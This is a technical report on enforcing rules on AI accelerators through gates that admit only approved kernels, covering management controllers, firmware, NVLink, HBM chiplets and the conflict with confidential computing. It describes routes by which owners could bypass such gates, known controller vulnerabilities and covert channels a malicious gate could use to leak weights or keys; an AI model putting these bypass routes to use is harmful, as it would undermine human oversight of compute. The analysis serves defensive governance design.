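Suppose a job on 64 accelerators has been training on sequences of 2,048 tokens and receives its first batch of 3,000-token sequences. Today, torch.compile's guards fail, it compiles new kernels, and training resumes. A gate that admits only kernels on a fixed list of hashes would block the new ones.

With signed templates, the approver has already signed kernels that accept any length up to, say, 8,192:

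1. The host launches the same code as before, with 3,000 as the length.
2. The gate recognises the kernel and checks that 3,000 is within the limit.
3. It works out how much memory the kernel will write. For 8 sequences with 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, that is 8 × 3,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 196,608,000 bytes, and the gate confirms that this fits in the permitted region.
4. Training continues without a pause. A length of 10,000 would fail at step 2, and the job would need padding, shorter sequences or a new approval.

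With an attested compiler:

1. The guards fail, and the job sends the captured graph and the new length to the compiler's isolated environment.
2. The environment checks the graph against the approver's rules, compiles it and signs the candidates.
3. The accelerators' gates check the signatures and admit the candidates for timing, and the job keeps the fastest.
4. All 64 accelerators resume with kernels made for 3,000 tokens.

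If steps 1 to 3 take a minute, the job loses 64 minutes of accelerator time. If each training step then takes 1 second, compared with 1.05 seconds with templates, the job makes up the delay after 1,200 steps of that length. A job that changes length once a day would therefore run faster with the compiler, but templates would be faster if every batch had a different length.

Wen and colleagues measured the same tradeoff on a very small scale. Compiling separately for four new sizes took 2.5 seconds in total. A single version for all sizes took 0.76 seconds to compile but ran 3.2% to 10.8% slower.

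### What the driver would have to tell the gate

The driver would need a separate command for loading code, so that the gate no longer had to pick kernels out of the data. The command would carry the kernel, its signature and a description of its arguments, and the gate would reply with a short number identifying the kernel. Loaders often fill in memory addresses in a kernel, which changes its bytes and therefore its hash. Either the gate would have to compute the hash and then fill in the addresses itself, or the compiler would have to produce code that doesn't need them filled in.

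Each launch command would then include the kernel's number, so the gate could look up which rules to apply. At 45,000 launches a second, these four-byte numbers would add 180 KB of traffic per second. A user would gain nothing by sending a false number, because the gate would still check the address in the command.

Programs queue many launches and learn of errors later, so a gate that dropped one launch from the middle of a queue would leave the later kernels working on data that was never written. The gate should therefore refuse code at loading wherever possible, and halt the whole queue if a launch breaks a rule. The driver should report the reason, such as an unknown hash, an expired approval or an argument outside its limits. Liu and colleagues' compiler compiles a new version of the code if no stored version fits the input, but if a version fails while running, it passes the error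 to the program and does not recompile. Compilers should handle a refusal the same way as a runtime error. Otherwise the framework might compile the same kernel again and be refused again.

A program could also fall back on approved library kernels, much as torch.compile leaves code it can't handle to ordinary PyTorch. But in distributed training the machines have to stay in step, and ezyang warns that if only one of them recompiles, the others may time out waiting for it. A refusal on one machine could have the same effect. The driver should let a job's list of hashes be submitted to every gate before the job starts, so that any refusal comes before the first training step.

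Recorded launch graphs would reduce the number of checks. A CUDA graph fixes the arguments and the number of threads for every kernel in it, so the gate could check a recording once and afterwards confirm only that it hadn't changed. A model that needs 283 launches per token would then need one check per token instead of 283. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, vLLM usually makes recordings only for batch sizes that are powers of two up to 128, so the gate would have eight recordings to approve.

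Freezing the arguments can waste work, because each recording must allow for the longest possible request. At first, the attention kernel started far more threads than short requests needed, and the waste nearly always outweighed the saving. After the kernel was rewritten to use a constant number of threads, the system with full recordings ran at 98.6% to 105.9% of the speed it reached with FlashAttention 3, a leading hand-tuned kernel. For a gate, the driver would also have to send recordings in a published format and submit any later edit for a new check.

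### Chips whose compilers take the whole program

Google's TPUs would be easier to adapt than GPUs. Their usual compiler, XLA, turns a whole computation, such as one training step, into a single program that fixes the operations and their order. One signature on that program covers what would be hundreds of separate launches on a GPU, including how the results of one operation feed the next, so an approver could apply a rule about training to one file. TPUs also perform a fairly small range of operations, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a reason a library of checkable operations might suffice. Amazon's Trainium chips have a similar compiler.

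New shapes are more of a nuisance, because changing one size usually means recompiling the whole program. TPU users already pad their data to a few standard sizes to avoid this, so a signed bundle would require less change from them than from GPU users. StableHLO is XLA's normal input, so compiling behind the gate would change little about how people write models.

The difference between TPUs and GPUs is narrowing. TPU programmers can write their own kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX, and an approver would have to examine these as closely as any GPU kernel. On GPUs, megakernels and PyTorch's precompiled training steps put more of the work into a single file.

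## Which paths into the chip avoid the host link?

A gate on the host link can block only what crosses that link. Data-centre accelerators have several other connections, because operators have to monitor, update and repair the chips, and because training a large model requires moving data between chips faster than PCIe allows. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, a typical case, each compute tray contains four Blackwell GPUs, two host processors and four network cards, according to Petrie and Aarne. NVLink switches connect each GPU to the other 71, and a separate management network reaches every tray through a small controller.

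| Path | What it is for | What it can change | What would close or govern it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Remote monitoring, updates and restarts | Firmware, power and the security mode | Signature checks inside the chip, attestation after every reset, a filter on management messages |
| Flash memory on the board | Storing start-up firmware and settings | Firmware and settings at the next start | Signature checks for firmware, attestation for settings |
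| Debug port | Testing chips and finding faults | Potentially anything, including running code | Disabling the port, with an enclosure around it |
| Links between accelerators | Sharing data during a joint job | Data, and code if it lands in the right memory | A gate for every connected chip, and control over which chips may connect |
| Network cards and drives | Loading data without a detour through the host's memory | Data, and code if it lands in the right memory | A relay at the accelerator's own connector |
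| Direct chip-to-chip link to the host processor | Doing the work of PCIe at higher speed | Anything the host can send | A check inside the accelerator or its memory |

### The controller beside the host

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own memory and network port. It works even when the main processor is off, so a technician can repair a machine from another building. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists a remote screen and keyboard and power control for the server as a whole, and temperature readings, performance counters and firmware updates for each GPU. Engineers call this out-of-band management because it doesn't depend on the host's operating system.

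The controller usually reaches the GPU over the System Management Bus (SMBus), a two-wire connection. At its top speed of 1 MHz, SMBus carries about 110 KB a second, so transferring the 6 GB of weights in a three-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours. Security settings, however, take only a few bytes. The H100's confidential-mode setting is a single bit that management software can change out of band, so blocking host-link requests to change it leaves the out-of-band route open. The attestation report that the gate requires after every reset would reveal a change made by either route.

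The gate also has to detect resets it did not request. A full reset normally interrupts the PCIe link, and a relay can detect that interruption. An age limit on reports gives the gate a second chance to catch a change.

NVIDIA's confidential mode does not trust the management controller. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which an adversary may reconfigure the GPU through the controller, rewrite its stored firmware, or unplug and reattach it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that, with the mode on, the GPU closes any management path that could reach a customer's data and limits the rest to anonymous readings of the card's health. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers, 2023) shows the management bus with only limited access, such as the ability to reset the GPU.

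NVIDIA's first white paper on the H100 describes the firewalls as inactive when confidential mode is off. The threat model also excludes denial of service, including cutting the GPU's power. This exclusion matters less for governance, since a chip without power cannot be used to break a rule, but an intruder who took over enough controllers could halt a data centre.

### MCTP, PLDM and the management card

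Two standards from DMTF, the industry body behind SPDM, cover much of this traffic. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries the messages. It gives each device a one-byte address and each message a type, and it works over SMBus, PCIe and several other connections. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines the content of many messages, such as sensor readings and firmware updates. In a PLDM update, the controller offers a firmware image, and the device requests it piece by piece, verifies it and reports the result. The controller then tells the device to activate the image, which may require a restart.

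Because the messages have types, a filter on the management bus could pass temperature readings and attestation reports but hold firmware updates. It would reassemble each firmware image, compute its hash and release it only if the hash was on the approver's list. SMBus is so slow that a cheap processor could keep up. The gate on the host link would need the same rules, since MCTP also runs over PCIe. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver uses MCTP to send the H100's security processor the message that starts the GPU's main firmware.

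In some servers the management controller sits on a separate card, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which follows an Open Compute Project standard. The same card can work with several motherboard designs, and an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne consider putting flexHEG's own logic on the card, since it already receives power readings and has little effect on the accelerator's speed. The NVL72 uses a version about 10% smaller than the standard, with the same electrical connections.

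The card is well placed to control the management path, although its position makes its readings of the accelerator easier to falsify. A card that enforced the approver's rules could block unapproved firmware and security-mode changes, while a relay on the host link handled kernels. The owner could remove the card as easily as a technician could install it, so the relay should stop admitting work if the card disappears.

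### Flaws in management controllers

An approver should not rely on an ordinary management controller to enforce these rules. On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, added a flaw that let attackers remotely bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its list of vulnerabilities already being exploited. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this was the first management controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July for applying the remedy or stopping use of the product.

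Many owners are slow to fix flaws in their controllers. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw*, reports that researchers found more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet with a flaw known since 2013. Researchers also keep finding new flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* describes more than a dozen, disclosed in August 2026, in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro, Huawei and others. Open-source controller software has had such flaws too. todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, describes critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges.

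Most of these flaws help an outsider break in. The owner of a governed accelerator already has the administrator's password, so a flaw with a lower severity score may matter more. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes one in NVIDIA systems based on the GB200, GB300 and B300. Someone with administrative access to the management controller could gain the same access to a second controller, the HGX Management Controller, and might then run code or tamper with data. The entry rates the severity at 6.7 out of 10, and the score would be higher if the attack did not require administrative access.

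NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced updated software for both kinds of controller in September. An owner who wanted to keep a flaw could simply not install the update. The GPU's attestation report covers the GPU's own firmware, so the gate would need separate reports from the controllers and should refuse work if either controller's software is out of date.

### Flash memory and debug ports

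A GPU's start-up firmware sits in flash memory on its board. The host or the management controller can update it, and a technician can rewrite the memory chip directly. The GPU may not be able to prevent the rewriting, but it can refuse to run the altered firmware. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 describes how the company strengthened this defence. The V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, and Ampere systems added an external controller that could recognise revoked versions. On Hopper and Blackwell, hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

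A firmware signature doesn't cover the settings stored beside the firmware, because owners need to change them. The gate has to rely on the attestation report for those settings. The gate could also keep its own record of the expected settings and stop if it finds an unexplained difference.

The usual debug port is JTAG (Joint Test Action Group), which engineers use to test chips and find faults. NVIDIA disables JTAG access in confidential mode. A third mode, for developers, keeps the encryption on but opens the performance counters, and the attestation report shows when this mode is in use. An approver could limit it to a small pool of machines for tuning kernels.

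A manufacturer could also close the port permanently by blowing a fuse before delivery. That would make it harder to diagnose faulty chips that customers return, so the manufacturer might prefer a lock that opens only with a signed request and erases the chip's secrets before opening.

### Other accelerators, network cards and drives

NVLink lets one GPU read and write another's memory without using the host link. If every GPU on the network has a gate with the same rules, a kernel from a host still has to pass one of them. A single GPU without a gate would give kernels a way around the others, so somebody has to control which chips can join the network. The memory that holds approved kernels should also be read-only to other GPUs.

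Petrie and Aarne describe a way to control membership, with a guarantee processor on each accelerator:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send to its partners and receives their public keys. In a decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a local list.
3. It creates a random session key and sends this to each approved partner, encrypted with that partner's public key.
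4. Hardware encrypts the traffic with the session keys, so an unapproved device can neither read it nor insert anything.

Using one session key per sender saves work when a chip sends the same data to many others. But anyone who compromised one recipient could imitate the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender occasionally sign a hash of its past traffic with a private key that the recipients don't have.

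They also propose a less demanding method for interlocks that cannot encrypt everything. The sender authenticates a secret, random selection of blocks, and the receiver checks some of them. If the receiver checks one block in 1,000 and someone alters 3,000 blocks, the chance of missing every change is about 5%. Sampling is much weaker for code because kernels are small. A 40,000-byte kernel fills ten 4 KB blocks, so the same check would miss all ten about 99% of the time. The receiver would therefore have to check every block of any transfer into memory that holds code.

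NVIDIA's existing protections are similar but serve a different purpose. Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers describe a firewall on the H100 that prevents other GPUs from reaching protected memory over NVLink. When Hopper GPUs work together, a related mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine and leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data but doesn't check whether a kernel is approved.

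Network cards and drives can also write directly to accelerator memory. In many servers, a PCIe switch connects the accelerator, the network card and the host. A gate between the switch and the host would miss traffic from the card to the accelerator, so the gate should be at the accelerator's own connector, where it would handle all traffic between the switch and the accelerator. It could then allow other devices to write only to memory marked as data, and block their access to control registers and code.

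The gate should not rely on the network card for this filtering, because network hardware has its own flaws. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reports a high-risk flaw in BlueField, NVIDIA's line of programmable network cards, that could let an attacker manipulate data. Vulners' *PT-2026-27503* describes a flaw in a microcontroller on B300 systems that could let someone change restricted settings, which might corrupt data or stop the system. Both flaws weaken the case for putting guarantee logic on the network card, at least without an independent review of its firmware.

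### When PCIe is no longer the main host link

In some of NVIDIA's newest systems, the host can reach the GPUs by a route other than PCIe. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that each Vera processor has a 1.8-terabyte-per-second NVLink chip-to-chip connection that lets it share memory with its GPUs. That is about 14 times the speed of an H100's PCIe link.

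A PCIe relay would miss anything sent over the faster chip-to-chip route. A relay for that route would be difficult to build because of its speed and because the short connections between neighbouring chips leave little space for another device. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack as one security domain containing 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* adds that every bus in the rack is encrypted, so a relay would also need the keys. For machines like these, a check inside the accelerator looks more practical than a separate device on the link.

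### Enclosing the whole tray

An enclosure around a server tray would put the flash memory, debug pins, management bus and chip-to-chip links out of physical reach. Power, cooling, network cables, NVLink and the management network would still have to cross its wall. The enclosure also wouldn't stop a command that arrived legitimately over the management network, so the tray would still need a filter on management messages.

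Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design than small ones, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. The disadvantages are that one breach exposes several chips and that technicians can't open a sealed tray for repairs. Hardware faults are common in large clusters. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a tray can keep working after a few failures. This would raise the cost of each tray, and the software would have to work around the failed chips.

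### A check beneath the memory

Whichever path a kernel takes, the accelerator normally stores it in its own memory before running it. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the main processor. A logic die at the bottom of each stack connects the memory to the processor (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*). Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance, proposes adding an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the stack.

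The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and produce signed evidence about the workload. This evidence would not depend on trusting the accelerator's main die. The chiplet could record snapshots of memory or the GPU's instructions, or check random samples of the computation and data transfers. Petrie argues that one design could suit several leading accelerators because they all use the HBM standard, and that the chiplet's position would make it hard to tamper with. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* reports over 1,000 wires between each HBM stack and the processor, so inserting a device there would be far harder than attaching one to a two-wire management bus.

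Checking kernels in a chiplet at each HBM stack would cover the multiple paths most completely, since kernels from PCIe, NVLink and network cards all end up in the same memory. But each chiplet would have to keep up with much more traffic than a relay on PCIe. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its five HBM stacks, so each chiplet would handle around 600 gigabytes a second, nearly five times as much as the PCIe relay. Accelerators also tend to spread neighbouring addresses across all the stacks for speed, so each chiplet might receive only about a fifth of a kernel. The chiplets would then have to combine their results before comparing a hash with an allowlist.

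Some important code, data and settings may never reach HBM. Security settings are in registers, some firmware runs from memory on the main die, and the processor keeps recently used code and data in its caches. The chiplet could confirm which kernels were in HBM, but an approver would still need attestation of the firmware and settings that control how those kernels run.

Petrie proposes attestation, and blocking would be harder. The chiplet could withhold the contents of an unapproved kernel when the processor tried to read it, but it would have to identify which addresses held code and complete its check without slowing ordinary reads. Checking each kernel as it was written to memory would allow more time, but the driver would first have to declare it as code.

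Nobody could add such a chiplet to an accelerator that has left the factory. The wait would probably be similar to the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for other integrated hardware, and both memory makers and accelerator makers would have to cooperate. Samsung and SK Hynix are already trying to add processors to HBM to make AI workloads more efficient, and Petrie and Aarne suggest these processors could also run guarantee logic.

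## Can workloads be inspected and kept confidential at once?

A gate has to read a kernel to approve it, but confidential computing is meant to stop anyone between the host and the accelerator from reading it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers, devices inserted into a connection such as PCIe, among NVIDIA's goals for its confidential mode. A relay on the host link is an interposer, and with the mode on, it would receive only ciphertext. The same kernel encrypts to different bytes each time, so a hash of the ciphertext would never match an allowlist.

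Developers have good reasons to want this protection. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic, so a gate that reads the link could reveal a model's design, and the weights cross the link too. Cloud customers also have duties to the people whose data they hold. Nertney and Mandakolathur attribute some of the demand to European and American privacy laws, including the American law on health records. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential software say it is intended for regulated industries that need to protect models and data on infrastructure they don't trust. According to VentureBeat, encryption lets such customers verify their protection instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven providers adopting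 the technology, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. A hospital that had promised its patients that no third party could read their records might have to leave a provider that installed a gate.

Verifiers can object, equally reasonably, that neither a developer's word nor ciphertext is evidence of what a workload does. NVIDIA's attestation report would show that the chip is genuine and that confidential mode is on, but nothing about the workload.

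The conflict is most serious when a developer rents its machines. A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't need protection from the machines' owner, so it could leave the mode off and would then worry mainly about the gate.

### Forty-four keys

On an H100, confidential mode works together with a protected virtual machine on the host, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the owner. The GPU blocks direct outside access to most of its own memory, which Gu and colleagues put at around 90% in their earlier study. A kernel then reaches the chip in four steps:

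1. When the GPU starts, the driver in the virtual machine and the GSP open a session under SPDM, the standard that also carries attestation messages. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read.
2. Each side derives the same 44 keys from that secret.
3. The driver encrypts the kernel and places it in a staging buffer, an area of host memory that the GPU and the machine's owner can both read.
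4. One of the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory.

NVIDIA's CUDA driver is closed source, so Gu and colleagues made an informed guess about the last two steps for kernels. They did observe the driver collecting the keys that these steps would need.

Different engines on the chip hold different keys:

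| Engine | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands, memory transfers and reports of memory faults | 6 |
| SEC2, a security processor | The channels that set up secure command queues, and commands to clear memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Code and data, with separate keys for each direction and for applications and the operating system | 32 |

Both ends also keep a counter for each channel and mix it into the encryption. The receiver uses its own count, so an old message fails the check if somebody sends it again. If a gate dropped one encrypted message, the two counts would no longer agree and the next message would fail. The gate could therefore block a forbidden kernel only by cutting the whole connection.

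### What remains readable

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data cross between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for leaks in each:

| Path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message lengths and other header fields |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The contents | The time taken, which hints at the size |
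| Reports of memory faults | The contents | The position of the newest report |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between host and GPU automatically | The working queues and their commands | Queue entries and completion signals for the SEC2 channel that sets up the others |
| Clearing memory | The commands, against alteration | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA, including kernels and launches | Probably everything sensitive | Unknown, because the driver is closed |

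Some of the gaps exist because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it cannot protect the signals it sends back.

These exposures, which are flaws for a cloud customer, would be almost the only information left to a gate. Message lengths can reveal which type of management command the driver has sent, and sizes and timing give some idea of what a program is doing. But a gate shouldn't depend on them. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, so a later driver may close the gaps. Size also can't identify a kernel reliably, since a user could pad one kernel to the length of another.

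Firmware is easier to inspect than kernels because the GPU's main firmware images cross the link before the encrypted session exists. Confidential mode therefore prevents a relay from checking kernels but still lets it check most firmware.

The mode also hinders some of the run-time checks described earlier. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it disables the performance counters, because an outsider could use them to infer what a program is doing. A system such as ShadowScope would therefore need either the developer mode or readings taken by the chip's own firmware.

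### Encryption built into PCIe

Staging buffers are a workaround, needed because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Two newer standards would make them unnecessary. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets in the PCIe hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) determines when a virtual machine may trust a device enough to let it into private memory, a process known as trusted device assignment:

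1. A trusted component on the host authenticates the device through SPDM and sets up the encryption. AMD uses its secure processor for this, and Intel a protected software module.
2. The virtual machine asks the device to lock its configuration.
3. The device reports its identity, firmware and settings, and the virtual machine decides whether to accept it.
4. Once accepted, the device reads and writes private memory directly. A bit in each packet marks the traffic as trusted.

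IDE leaves most of a packet's header readable by default, because switches need the address to route the packet. A gate could still filter by sender and address, but it could not read a kernel. It would also lose most of the clues in the table above, since the command queues could move into private memory.

PCIe also allows hop-by-hop encryption, in which each switch decrypts a packet and encrypts it again for the next link. A gate built as a switch could read traffic in that mode. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur want any switch between the processor and the GPU to pass packets through still encrypted, so that only the two ends hold keys.

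Support was still incomplete in 2026. The processor, the GPU, any switch between them, the firmware and the drivers must all support the feature. NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs can use it with a compatible processor. But version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, according to its release notes as reported by Gu and colleagues. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a B200 server on which the necessary support was not yet shipping in June 2026.

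Linux 6.19 added the kernel's first support for link encryption in February 2026. That month Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for AMD processors that lets a virtual machine lock and accept a device. This code is the second of four planned phases. The third will open private memory and registers to the device, and the fourth will add certificates and measurements.

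These standards may not cover the main traffic in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, where the host connects to its GPUs over encrypted NVLink. If they don't, a gate's designers would have to work with a proprietary scheme as well as the public standards.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protection was on. Yang, Sonji and Jog ran a wide range of ordinary GPU programs on an H100 NVL for *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*.

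| Measurement | Hardware and date | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting one kernel | B200, June 2026 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Launching a kernel, average | H100 NVL, 2025 | 1 | 1.42 times as long |
| Copying from host to GPU | B200, June 2026 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Copy operations, average | H100 NVL, 2025 | 1 | 5.8 times as long |
| Short write from one GPU to another | B200, June 2026 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |
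| One training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | B200, June 2026 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s |

The copying figure for the B200 is uncertain, because another test in the same study reached about 10 GB/s with the protection on. Whichever figure is right, the main limit is encryption on the host, which uses only about one processor core per GPU. The protection has little effect on most kernels once they are running. Yang and colleagues found that running times rose by 0.48% on average, except in programs that relied on unified memory, which became far slower.

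How much the protection slows a whole workload depends mostly on how often the software interrupts the GPU. Asad and Grunseid simulated the generation of one token with about 181 separate launches, and the step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When they recorded all the launches as one CUDA graph, it took only 1.04 times as long. Recorded graphs would also reduce the number of checks a gate has to make.

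With well-configured software, a large model on four or eight B200s ran about 1.5% to 3% slower. Standard software on one GPU ran 34% to 39% slower because the program had to wait for each token to come back through the staging buffer. Training at 16-bit precision on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer, entirely because traffic between GPUs was encrypted.

Performance losses on a rented cloud can be larger than in these best cases. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on Google Cloud. Total output fell by 15% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger, and users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

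### Where the check could go

Encrypted code must be decrypted before it runs, because the chip cannot run ciphertext. Each proposal for combining inspection with secrecy either places the check where the code is readable or uses a substitute for reading it. In the table, "owner" means whoever controls the machine.

| Approach | Who holds the session keys | Who can read the code | Could the owner skip the check? |
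|---|---|---|---|
| The session ends at the gate and another begins | The virtual machine, the gate and the chip | The gate, which can also read weights and prompts | Yes, by removing the gate, unless the chip accepts sessions only from that gate |
| A checker runs in the virtual machine | The virtual machine and the chip | The checker | Yes, by starting a machine without the checker, unless the chip demands proof of it |
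| The chip's firmware checks | The virtual machine and the chip | The firmware | Only by defeating the chip's own security |
| The gate receives only hashes | The virtual machine and the chip | The chip | No, if the chip computes the hashes and waits for an answer; yes, if the driver computes them |
| The user proves compliance | The virtual machine and the chip | The user and the chip | Yes, unless the chip ties the proof to the kernel it runs |

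#### Ending the session at the gate

The gate would hold one encrypted session with the virtual machine and another with the GPU. It would decrypt each kernel, compare it with the allowlist and re-encrypt it for the GPU. The research system ccAI already decrypts traffic at a relay, though to protect the customer.

A gate cannot enter NVIDIA's existing session undetected, because the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificate and the gate lacks the matching private key. Customers would therefore have to accept the gate's own certificate and attestation report, and NVIDIA's driver would need changes to allow this. The gate would then check the GPU on the customers' behalf.

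The gate can decrypt and re-encrypt data fast enough for current confidential transfers, which reach 10 GB/s. One processor core on Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, so doing both steps at 10 GB/s would take about one and a half cores. Direct PCIe encryption might allow transfers at the full 51.6 GB/s. That would take more than seven cores, so the gate would need dedicated circuits.

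The more serious problem is how much the gate could read. NVIDIA uses separate keys for traffic to and from the GPU, so a gate that held only the keys for traffic to the GPU could not read the model's answers. It could still read weights and prompts, which travel in the same direction as kernels and share a key with any kernels sent through the same copy engine. To prevent this, NVIDIA could reserve one of the eight copy engines for code and give the gate only that engine's key. The chip would then have to refuse to run anything that arrived through the other seven, or users could send kernels disguised as data.

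#### Checking inside the virtual machine

A checker in the protected virtual machine could examine kernels before the driver encrypts them. Attestation could prove to an outsider which checker was running, and neither the approver nor the cloud company would handle the code.

The user normally controls everything in that machine, so the checker would have to run in a more privileged layer that the user cannot change. It would also have to hold the keys and do the encryption itself, without giving applications any keys. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver passes the copy-engine keys to the part of CUDA that runs inside the application's process. An application with those keys might encrypt a kernel itself and bypass a checker elsewhere in the machine.

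Existing attestation is also insufficient here because the virtual machine checks the GPU, but the GPU does not check which software is in the virtual machine. A governed chip would have to require evidence of that software and stay idle without it, even if someone switched confidential mode off. The evidence would be only as reliable as the processor's isolation, and Gu and colleagues list published flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions.

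#### Checking inside the chip

Firmware on the GPU could hash each kernel after the copy engine decrypts it and before its first launch. This would not expose the code to anyone else, because the GPU already holds it in decrypted form. If secure boot required this firmware in every mode, an owner could not start the GPU without the check.

NVIDIA would have to write and sign that firmware, and a rival state might not trust NVIDIA's assurance that the check was honest. Petrie has proposed putting a guarantee chiplet beneath the GPU's memory, and this could provide an independent check. The H100 protects its memory with access controls instead of encryption, so the chiplet could read kernels without keys. It could also read the weights and prompts, so the developers' objection would apply again.

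#### Revealing only hashes

The chip could send the hash of each new kernel to a separate gate and wait for an answer before running it. A hash does not reveal a private kernel's instructions, and the gate could be an open design that both sides had examined. The chip has to compute the hash itself, because if the driver computed it, a user could report the hash of an approved kernel and send a different kernel.

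Anyone with a copy of a public kernel library such as cuBLAS can compute its kernels' hashes and recognise them in a list. Sending every hash to the gate in order could therefore reveal a good deal about a model's structure. The chip could instead compare the hashes with a signed allowlist internally and send the gate only the result.

An approver also needs a basis for adding a private kernel to the list. The attested compiler described earlier could provide one, and the approver would learn only the kernel's hash and that it met the rules.

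#### Proving compliance

Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove some statements without revealing the information behind them. A developer might use one to prove that the kernel with a certain hash passes the approver's validator, while keeping the kernel itself private. The chip would still have to confirm that it was running the kernel with that hash.

These proofs take far more computing than the work they describe. Suppose they take 10,000 times as much. Honeycomb's analysis of the kernels that train NanoGPT took 162 milliseconds, so a proof of it would take about 27 minutes, which is tolerable for something a developer does once per version. A proof covering a month-long training run would take more than 800 years on the same machines. For now, proofs look more useful for rules about individual kernels than for rules about whole workloads.

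Hashing code inside the chip and using an open gate to admit or reject it seems the most promising combination for rented machines. Customers' data stays between the virtual machine and the GPU, as it does now, but the verifier has to rely more on the chip's manufacturer. A verifier who can't accept that has to put an independent device where it can read the code, and the customer then has to trust that device.

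### What a pass-or-fail gate gives away

An auditable gate could examine a kernel, delete its copy and report only "pass" or "fail". This would ease much of the developers' fear about confidentiality. How much information still leaks depends on how often the gate reports and who can change its rules.

A malicious gate could leak secrets through its reports. At one bit a day, it would take about 130 million years to send the 6 GB of weights in a three-billion-parameter model. If the gate gave a separate verdict on each of 45,000 launches a second, it could send them in 12 days, provided nobody compared the verdicts with the work. The gate should therefore report rarely, at fixed times, and let the owner read each report before it is sent.

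Even a leak of one bit a day could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 256 days. NVIDIA's session keys reduce this risk somewhat because the system destroys them whenever the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Digital signatures are a less obvious risk, because many signature methods use a random number and a dishonest gate could hide tens of bytes in its choice of that number. A method that permits only one valid signature for each message would prevent this.

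An approver could also learn which kernels a company uses by changing the allowlist. If it removed one kernel and the company's job stopped, it would know the company had been using that kernel. It could find one kernel among a million in about 20 rounds by removing half the remaining candidates each time. Announcing changes in advance and applying the same list to every gate would make such a search obvious and slow.

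Even when everyone is honest, a burst of refusals from the gate could reveal that a developer was trying new kernels, and a competitor might infer from the timing that a new model was coming. The gate could send the details to the developer alone and report to the verifier only that nothing forbidden ran. A blocked attempt does not break a rule, so the verifier usually does not need to know about it.

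Detailed logs reveal much more. A log of kernel hashes from the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B model would show a pattern repeating 28 times per token, which would reveal the number of layers. If the log included the kernels' arguments, it would also show the sizes of the matrices. Launch times alone could indicate how many requests a company serves and when its training runs start and stop.

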